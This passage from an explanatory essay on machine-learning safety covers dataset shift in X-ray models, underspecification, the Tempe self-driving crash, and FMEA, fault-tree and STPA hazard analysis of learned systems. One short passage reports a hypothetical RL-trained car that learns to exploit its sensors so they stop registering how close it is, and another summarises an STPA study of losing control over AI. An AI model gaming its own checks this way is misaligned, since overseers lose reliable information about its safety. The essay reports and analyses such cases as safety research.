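Zech and colleagues then tested whether the pneumonia model was exploiting the difference. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing part of the study because it isolates the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates.

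Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came partly from its labels, which counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Labelling habits also vary between hospitals, so this doesn't weaken the result. A hospital can't avoid the problem simply by training its own model. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their portable X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could also use the type of scanner as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

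### Drawing what can change

According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, training a model is arguably pointless unless developers assume something about how future data will differ, because the model's performance could otherwise be arbitrarily poor. They have to state what will stay the same, and a causal graph is one way to do so. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first helps to produce the second.

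In a causal diagram of the pneumonia study, one arrow would run from pneumonia to cloudy lungs. Two more would run from the hospital, one to the metal token, because each hospital marks its X-rays in its own way, and one to pneumonia, because hospitals admit different patients. No arrow connects the token and the disease, but the hospital affects both, so the token predicts the disease in the pooled data. Training adjusts the model to use anything that predicts the label, including the token. In a hospital with different tokens or different patients, the model's prediction can be wrong.

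*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) adds a square to the graph for each mechanism that may change, with an arrow pointing to the variable that mechanism produces. A model is stable if its predictions don't depend on any of the squares.

One example is a model for diagnosing lung cancer. The disease causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, who are also at risk of heart disease. The records don't include smoking status. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, and the causal diagram marks this difference with a square node that has an arrow to aspirin.

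Suppose half the patients smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, 9.1% of the patients on aspirin have cancer, compared with 3.5% of the rest. At a hospital that prescribes aspirin equally to both groups, 6% of patients have cancer whether or not they take it. A model trained at the first hospital and moved to the second will overestimate the risk for patients on aspirin and underestimate it for everyone else.

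Dropping aspirin from the model doesn't help, because what chest pain means then depends on how many patients are taking something for it. Subbaswamy and colleagues keep aspirin but restrict how the model uses it:

$$P_A(T \mid C) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A)$$

*T*, *C* and *A* stand for whether the patient has cancer, has chest pain and takes aspirin. *P(T)* is the overall rate of cancer, and *P(C | T, A)* is the probability of chest pain given the patient's cancer and aspirin status. The developer calculates the product for cancer and for no cancer, then scales the two results to add up to one. The formula accounts for aspirin's effect on chest pain, since a patient on aspirin may feel none and still have cancer. It doesn't rely on the link between aspirin and smoking, which is the one that varies between hospitals.

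For the pneumonia model, a developer would mark both the way a hospital produces its images and the rate of pneumonia among its patients. The model would then have to rely on how pneumonia changes the lungs. The method is harder to apply to an X-ray than to a table of records because it needs named variables, and an X-ray is a grid of pixels. Zech and colleagues divided a sample of NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would therefore leave other clues to the hospital in the image.

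Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns only stable formulas, but the proof assumes that the graph is right. If the developer overlooks arthritis, which can cause chest pain and also lead people to take aspirin, the observed link between aspirin and pain depends partly on who gets aspirin, so the formula varies with prescribing habits. Failing to mark a mechanism as changeable has the same effect. Test data from the training hospital can't reveal either mistake, because the mechanisms haven't changed there. Marking too many mechanisms as changeable is safer but discards useful information.

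A stable model can be less accurate than ordinary regression even when the graph is right. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression did better than the stable model when prescribing habits differed only slightly from those in the training data, and much worse when they differed a lot. They also tried the method on bicycle-rental data, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, with a graph they had to guess. Their method had the lowest error of the four they compared in three of eight tests and the highest in two, where it was at worst 15% above that of ordinary regression. The method is therefore most useful when developers expect large changes and know where they will come from.

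More recent evidence on how well medical models transfer is mixed. Epic's second sepsis model did well in all four health systems of the 2026 test, though better in some than in others. Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the original dataset but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which covered an overlapping period and ran eleven months longer. The drop may reflect a change in the disease or the patients, but Shenouda and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on which patients were in the training set, by drawing a new training set from the first dataset 200 times.

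### Equal scores, different models

Models trained on the same data can have equal test scores but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, because the data and the score don't determine which of many possible models training produces.

Suppose that two signs each match the diagnosis of pneumonia in 90% of a hospital's X-rays. One is a cloudy patch on the lung, and the other is the label of a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. A developer trains a network on these X-rays twice, starting from different random parameters. One model relies on the patch and the other on the label, and both are 90% accurate on the test set. At a clinic with only portable scanners, the model that relies on the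 label diagnoses pneumonia in every patient.

The new clinic's data expose a flaw the failing model already had, since the model that relies on the patch may work just as well there. To tell the two models apart beforehand, the developer needs test images in which the signs conflict, such as portable scans of healthy lungs. Underspecification also limits how long safety evidence stays valid. If a manufacturer retrains its detector every month, a new version may have the same score as the old one but rely on something else, so the manufacturer has to repeat those tests each time.

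### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and going 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

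| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
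| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history. It treated objects of class "other" as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

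With 1.2 seconds left, the system placed the woman in the car's path. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, the software held back braking for one second in such an emergency and gave the operator no warning during that time. After that second, a collision was unavoidable within the braking limit. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

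Besides the one-second delay, a software limit on how quickly braking could build up also kept the car's speed high. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, but under the build-up limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit fourfold.

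Burton's chain fits the beginning of this sequence well. The cause was a design that left out people crossing between crosswalks, even though Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally met such people. This design left the system with two insufficiencies. It couldn't settle on a class for a person with a bicycle, and it couldn't predict a path without a settled class. The woman crossing the road was the triggering condition, and the wrong classes were the model errors. In the chain's next step, later processing should compensate for the error, but here it made things worse. A wrong class need not have mattered, since a car should avoid anything moving into its lane. But the software discarded her past positions, so misclassifying her also led it to mispredict her path.

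Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. This is a remedy during operation for a kind of error for which Burton's table lists none. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. It classified the woman correctly and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping past positions contributed.

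The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But Uber had weakened or removed several other safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking on, assuming ideal sensor performance. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing them. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside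 a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The failure was that the car kept driving toward a person in its path. It had several causes, and no single one was "the" cause. An attentive operator or Volvo's braking system would probably have saved the woman's life, and better path prediction might have too. Which cause an investigator puts first depends on whether they want to assign blame or prevent the next crash.

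A linear chain gives the order of events in the last six seconds, but it leaves out how the safeguards depended on one another. The software held back braking because the operator was supposed to take over. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. Each improvement to the software could therefore make the operator a less dependable backup. Engineers can see this effect only by analysing the whole control structure, including the operator and the company. Learned systems can also change the data used to train later versions. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that a decision-support tool may alter the practice it was trained on. For example, if a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients earlier, fewer of those patients may go on to meet the definition of sepsis, and the next model will be trained on records in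 which the alerts for them look like false alarms.

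## Hazard analysis applied to learned systems

The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash after a woman had died. In hazard analysis, engineers try to do the same work before an accident, using a description of the system. They commonly choose among three methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part can fail and trace the effects upward. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work down to its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe commands and decisions, including those that occur when every part is working. Engineers devised all three methods for systems designed piece by piece, and a trained model has no such pieces.

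### One row of an FMEA

An FMEA is a table. A team lists the steps of a process or the functions of a component, and then the ways each can go wrong, which are its failure modes. For every failure mode the team writes down a cause and an effect and gives three scores from 1 to 10: *S* for the severity of the effect, *O* for how often the failure occurs, and *D* for how likely it is to escape detection. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

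$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, filled in such a table for a model that could, for example, mark tumours on PET/CT scans. A physician reads the scan with the model's marks and decides on treatment. The table covers the model and the steps after it, but not the making of the scan. It follows a procedure that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine designed for whole clinical workflows. That association had found that errors in radiation therapy came more often from workflow than from equipment or software, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. The row for the model's main weakness looks like this:

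| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model prediction | Model not robust to variation in its input | Faulty output, such as an unmarked tumour | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Occurrence is only 3 because the team doesn't expect anyone to tamper with the scans or ordinary variation to affect the model much. Severity is 8 because an unmarked tumour can lead to the wrong treatment. Detectability gets the worst score, 10, because the team assumed that no experienced specialist reviews the images. A hardware failure in the same model scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, since hardware rarely breaks and staff notice when it does. The scores are illustrative, but a hospital can use the row to decide where to act. If a specialist reviews every scan and the team lowers the detectability score to 2, the product falls from 240 to 48.

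The product ranks risks poorly. In the same table, a physician's own misreading scores 120 (3 × 10 × 4), and so does a misreading that follows from faulty model output (6 × 10 × 2), although the second happens more often and is easier to catch. A catastrophic failure that seldom happens (*S* = 10, *O* = 2) and a trivial one that happens constantly (*S* = 2, *O* = 10) would also both score 120 if *D* is 6 for both, so a hospital that works through its list by score would give them equal priority.

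Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the scores is misleading. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of the three scores, and 60, 72 and 120 can each arise from 24 different combinations. Raising severity by one point also has uneven effects, adding 64 to the product for a failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 (severity first) but only 24 for one scored 8 × 3 × 8.

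Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks, which give only an order. On the scale Mercolli and colleagues used, an occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01% and a score of 10 means one above 5%. The top score therefore represents a frequency more than 500 times the lowest, but the formula counts it as only ten times. If each step up the scale multiplied the frequency by about the same factor, adding the ranks would approximate the true risk better than multiplying them. Mercolli and colleagues also doubt that simple multiplication is meaningful. A team can avoid the worst errors by sorting failures by severity first and using the product only to compare failures of similar severity.

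### AND and OR

FMEA teams consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook combinations of failures, which fault trees are designed to analyse. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst writes the accident at the top and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until the events are too basic to divide, then looks for the smallest sets of basic events that produce the accident.

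Mercolli and colleagues drew a fault tree for the tumour workflow with "wrong treatment" at the top. Either a wrong prescription or a mistake in giving the treatment can cause it, so an OR gate joins the two. On the model's branch, a wrong prescription requires faulty output from the model AND a physician who doesn't recognize the error. Faulty output can come from a bad input OR from the model itself. They argue that because of the AND gate, even an unreliable model can be part of a safe workflow, though they advise against relying on a single barrier.

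How much protection the AND gate gives depends on how the two events are related:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose the model misses a tumour in 5% of the patients who have one, and the physician misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, both miss in 0.5% of these patients. But faint tumours are hard for both to detect. If the physician misses half of the tumours that the model misses, both miss in 2.5% of these patients, five times as many. The model can also cause the physician's error, since a physician who trusts its marks may look less closely at unmarked areas. Multiplying 5% by 10% assumes that the misses are independent, which is false for common-cause failures.

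The fault tree also needs a probability for each basic event. For a pump, an engineer can estimate this from the records of similar pumps. The model's 5% holds only for one version of the model and a certain mix of patients, so anyone who retrains the model or uses it on smaller tumours needs a new estimate. Even without probabilities, the tree shows which combinations of events can cause the failure. Analysts often combine fault trees with an FMEA. Nine of the 11 fault-tree studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* did so.

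### STPA on a deterioration alert

STPA comes from Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, in which somebody or something that should have kept the system in a safe state did not. As an example, suppose a hospital ward uses a model that reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results every hour and estimates the risk that the patient will need intensive care within a day. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the model sends an alert to the nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and, if worried, calls a rapid-response team.

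The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. One is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury that earlier treatment would have prevented (L1). Another is that a patient suffers injury from treatment they didn't need (L2). They then name the hazards, the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses:

- H1: a patient is deteriorating and no clinician is attending to them (L1).
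- H2: clinicians are busy with a patient who doesn't need them while another patient does (L1).
- H3: a patient is receiving powerful treatment without needing it (L2).

Real hospital analyses have the same form. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, lists 12 hazards, from treating the wrong patient to delays during treatment. It links each hazard to losses such as harm to the patient or damage to the department's reputation.

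Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Here a hospital committee sets the threshold, the model alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the team, and the team treats the patient. In the other direction, nurses measure the patient's pulse and breathing and enter the results, which are the model's only information about changes at the bedside. The diagram already shows a gap, because the committee receives a monthly count of alerts but no reports of patients who deteriorated without one.

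The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the alert, they might write:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The model sends no alert while a patient is deteriorating unnoticed | H1 |
| Provided | The model sends an alert for a stable patient during another patient's emergency | H2, H3 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The alert arrives an hour after the patient's breathing began to fail | H1 |
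| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The alert clears after one normal reading, though the patient is still getting worse | H1 |

The harm from an unneeded alert (the second row) is easy to underestimate. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* notes that a trial of an alert for acute kidney injury found possible harm in some contexts.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action could occur. The model might send no alert because its training data held few patients on beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse from rising. The night staff might have measured the patient only once in eight hours. The committee might have raised the threshold after complaints about false alarms. The analysts also look for cases where a correct alert does no good. A nurse may ignore it after a run of false ones, or assume that the doctor received it too. *Safety design guidelines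 for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists similar causes for an AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, including over-reliance, incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and clinicians' misunderstanding of how the system works.

Some of the causes involve no broken part. Nurses who trust the alert may measure healthy-looking patients less often. The model then works with older data and may send fewer alerts, which the nurses take as a sign that their patients are well. An FMEA team might list "measurement taken late" as a failure in the nurse's step, but nothing in the table would lead them to connect it with the nurse's trust in the alert. The STPA diagram shows both the alerts going to the nurse and the measurements going to the model. The finding leads to a testable requirement: when a patient's measurements are more than two hours old, the screen must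 show that the model is not monitoring that patient.

Analysts using STPA don't estimate likelihoods, so their list of findings is unranked. The list also grows fast. According to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a small system with 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them.

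### Whether a model has failure modes

Salay and colleagues argued that existing failure analysis applies to learned components because every fault in them results in "an incorrect output for some input". But they saw a need for new ways to find the faults, which can be in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's layout. They recommended that ISO 26262 require fault-detection tools suited to machine learning.

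Salay and colleagues thought the existing analysis could handle even stranger cases. In one case, engineers train a car by trial and error and penalize it for driving too close to others. The car learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Salay and colleagues reasoned that the cause is a fault in the penalty, which an analyst can trace like any other fault.

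"Incorrect output for some input" gives an analyst almost nothing to list. A valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, and an engineer can write a row for each, with its own physical cause, and look up how often such valves fail. For a pedestrian detector, the analyst can separate missed people, phantom people and people reported in the wrong place. This is enough to trace effects, and Mercolli and colleagues needed no more to fit their model into the table. But the column for causes stays nearly empty, and an entry such as "model not robust" doesn't identify which tumours the model will miss.

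With a conventional program, the analyst would fill the column by dividing the program into functions and asking how each could go wrong. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that FMEA and fault trees depend on such divisions. A conventional robot has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, but a network trained end to end, from sensor readings to motor commands, does not.

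Salay and colleagues conceded much of this in the same paper. They wrote that the component level no longer exists when one network does everything from raw camera images to steering, and they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs. They also wanted a broader definition of hazard, to cover drivers who stop watching the road because the automation seems so capable, even though no part has malfunctioned. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the system is learned. Existing failure analysis works reasonably well for a learned detector inside a system that engineers designed, because the parts around it still have functions and the analyst can treat the detector as a single component. It works less well as the learned component takes over more of the system.

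STPA only partly avoids this problem. Analysts can list unsafe alerts without examining the model's internals, because they divide the situation into four cases and don't need to break down the model itself. But to explain why the model would fail to issue an alert, they need to know for which patients its output is wrong. They have to find this out by testing the model, because a diagram doesn't show it.

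### First impressions from practitioners

People who review machine-learning products met the same difficulty when they tried the methods. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 of them at six companies. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The practitioners then talked through how they would apply each method to a system they had worked on.

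Practitioners liked the structure, since their own reviews followed no standard process. They could list the functions of a product, such as logging a user's meals, or the steps in building one, but some said that dividing up the model itself would be hard. A research scientist explained that a large model's functions are spread throughout it and "the boundaries are not there anymore". They also found it hard to draw a control structure for a model. Several thought FMEA paid too little attention to where and by whom a product would be used. They expected STPA to demand more training and more coordination between teams.

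These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, who were thinking more about social and ethical risks, such as discrimination, than about physical injury. The study shows where newcomers get stuck, but it can't show what trained analysts would find with either method.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then applied both methods to an image generator for artists, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For training data preparation, they found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. For the generator combined with its content filters, they found 14 and 16. Both analyses included the possibility that a filter for foreign words would also remove new English words, including slang from particular social groups. Only the STPA included the possibility that the ethics team would send its filtering requirements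 to the product team too late. Counting findings is a weak way to compare the methods because the similar totals don't show this difference.

Some of the 30 practitioners also doubted that either method could handle a model with no defined use, or with hundreds of uses. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STPA to ask how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. For each part of a simple control loop (the controller, its picture of the situation, its sensors and its actuators), they list what could go wrong because AI is involved. The AI in their worked example has a defined use, monitoring chats for an intelligence agency, so the example doesn't address the practitioners' doubt. The framework doesn't yet cover multi-agent or self-modifying AI systems, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues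 call it an open question whether it would apply to AI with general or superhuman abilities.

### A delivery drone in the wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that nobody can divide a learned controller into functions, so they divide its mission instead. They studied a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained one network to fly the whole mission by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They then split the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They can test each phase separately even though the network learned them together.

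For obstacle avoidance, they listed four unsafe control actions: the drone fails to avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. They then searched for the conditions that cause these actions by flying the drone past a tree in different winds. They report 20 rollouts (simulated flights) in still air and 20 in a wind of 9 metres per second. The 95% confidence intervals in the table assume 20 flights at each of the other wind speeds too, which fits the percentages.

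| Wind (m/s) | Successful flights | Range consistent with 20 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 | 40% | 19–64% |

Twenty flights are enough to show that this drone performs much worse in a 9 m/s wind than in still air, because a gap as large as 20 successes to 11 would almost never arise by chance. They can't show that it performs worse at 18 m/s than at 9. They also provide little evidence about its safety in good conditions, since a drone that crashed on one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 flights in a row.

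Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in training, but the data don't support this. At 4.5 m/s, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. More seriously, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum even in still air. Their analysis lists this as a hazard and their first safety constraint forbids it, but they still counted the flights as successes. This is the same mistake as scoring a detector on frames when the requirement was about signs.

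The testing also exposed a gap in the list of unsafe actions, which covers only reactions that are missing, unneeded, late or weak. Most of the failures at 9 m/s were attributed to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong, but the list doesn't include swerving too hard around a real obstacle.

It is unclear how much STPA added here. Anyone who thought of testing the drone in wind would have seen the drop. The method's main contribution was having the analysts check each phase of the mission against a list of conditions, including sensor noise and delayed motors, but they reported results only for wind and a cluster of three trees. RL-STPA is also supposed to feed its findings back into training. The analysts added training stages at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they did not report how the retrained drone performed, so whether this feedback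 makes a drone safer remains untested.

### Drafts from language models

Much of the work in STPA is writing hundreds of similar sentences, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, together with losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They rated 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies with different setups had found that about half of the output, or less, was correct.

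The scenario ratings look too generous. The analysis was of aircraft brakes, but the researchers had left some hazards from other systems in the prompt, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned such hazards. In one, a communication error stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. The brake example also came from the *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen in training.

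In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the same model to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 groups with a stake in the app, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They said they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. They still relied on people to judge which hazards mattered.

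The error rates are out of date because far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The way both studies measured success is a more lasting problem. They assessed what the model wrote, but the most harmful errors in a hazard analysis are omissions. A draft with 50 correct items would get a perfect score even if it omitted the hazard that later kills someone. A long, fluent draft may also make the omission harder to notice, because reviewers focus on what is on the page.

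### Comparing a method with expert review

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment with 21 students is the closest thing to a fair comparison of fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Groups of seven took turns applying the three methods to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
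|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most safety requirements, both in total and per minute. But there were only nine group reports, one for each pairing of method and system. None of the systems contained a learned component, and no group worked without a method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but they divide each method's requirements by the total that all three methods produced, so the three shares add up to 100%. The column therefore compares only how many requirements each method produced, and a hazard that every group missed doesn't lower any method's score.

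Counting the hazards an analysis missed requires a list that doesn't come from the analysts. Shebl and colleagues used incident reports to check FMEAs that two hospital teams had carried out on the use of two antibiotics. The reports from the preceding three years included 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A British radiotherapy centre did slightly better, with an FMEA that failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. Both figures concern familiar workflows without a learned model, and a team analysing a new model has less experience to draw on.

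Incident reports are incomplete because staff report only what they notice and the worst accidents may not have happened yet. The comparison also needs a group of experts who review the same system without a prescribed method. Without that group, a long list of hazards may be due to the analysts' knowledge and the time they spent rather than to the method.

A convincing study would randomly assign experienced teams to STPA, FMEA or unaided review, and give every team the same documents and number of hours. The systems would contain learned components with weaknesses that the organizers knew from testing or from unpublished incidents. The Tempe crash would be a poor choice because analysts who have read about it would almost certainly find its causes, as would any language model trained on the reports. Assessors who didn't know which method each team had used would merge duplicates, discard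 false hazards and grade the rest by severity. The main result would be the number of serious known weaknesses that each team missed.

The organizers could also estimate how many hazards nobody found, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found about half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total, and about ten are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious hazards.

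A longer list of hazards is of little use unless it leads to fewer injuries, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy*, a study of lung radiotherapy, reports that something went wrong in the workflow for 7 of 63 control patients and 2 of 65 patients whose workflow followed an FMEA. The difference is promising but could be chance (p = 0.093). A study would need about 160 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Most of these events were mishaps such as defective moulds. Deaths are far rarer, so detecting a similar proportional reduction in deaths would take a much larger study.

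## Severity, shared failures and catastrophe

Saria and Subbaswamy warned of catastrophic effects without defining them, and engineers in different fields define the term differently. Under the US military's system-safety standard, a hazard is catastrophic if it could kill one person. American aviation regulators use the word only for failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The military threshold suits medicine and driving better, because failing to detect a tumour or a pedestrian usually kills one person at a time. A catastrophic effect is therefore death or irreversible harm of similar gravity.

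A learned system can cause catastrophe through a single error with grave consequences, as in Tempe, or through one weakness that causes many errors, each of which may look minor. Suppose 10% of septic patients die, and an hour's delay in treatment raises that share by 4%, to 10.4%. The difference is barely noticeable for one patient, but a model that delays treatment by an hour for 10,000 septic patients causes 40 more deaths, and no doctor could tell which patients died because of the delay.

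### A definition of safety

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies a definition of safety from the general engineering literature to trained models. Under this definition, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold. Safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. Risk is the expected cost, which analysts can calculate if they know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they don't know the probabilities or know them only in part. A roulette player, for example, faces risk, and also faces epistemic uncertainty if the wheel may be rigged.

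A training algorithm normally reduces the average loss over *m* training examples:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *h* is the model, *x_i* is an example's input, *y_i* is the right answer, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from that answer. Lowering the average of *L* usually lowers risk, but only partly, because *L* doesn't measure how much an error harms a person. Developers can partly correct for this, for example by counting a missed cancer as much as fifty false alarms.

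The average reflects epistemic uncertainty even less. The training examples may be sparse, or they may come from different circumstances than the cases the model will be used on. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, and give the example of someone in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion and resembles nobody else in the data. The model's output for that person depends on its built-in assumptions, so such cases were inspected manually. A good average also describes losses over many cases, and the actual losses over a small number can be much higher.

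Varshney and Alemzadeh studied loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname is a strong indicator of religion and caste. Using the surname raised the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair. An ordinary loss function favours the more accurate model because it counts only the lender's losses, and the lender loses nothing by refusing someone who wouldn't repay. But a refused applicant goes without the panels whether or not they would have repaid.

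It is less clear whether the loan refusal is severe enough to count as a safety issue. Varshney and Alemzadeh count harmful decisions about people when the effect is almost immediate, and exclude cases such as an advertisement for a lower-paying job, where the harm is delayed and hypothetical. But a missed tumour belongs in a safety analysis even though the harm may take years and another scan may prevent it. The severity and likelihood of the eventual harm matter more than how soon it comes. By that standard, whether the loan refusal counts depends on whether the family can borrow elsewhere.

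A hospital can estimate how many tumours it misses because doctors later diagnose many of them between screenings, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Processing more applications doesn't reduce that uncertainty unless the lender approves some people the model would refuse.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers grade harm more concretely. Under ISO 26262, they consider each hazard in a particular driving situation and give it three grades:

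| Grade | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90% to 99% could |
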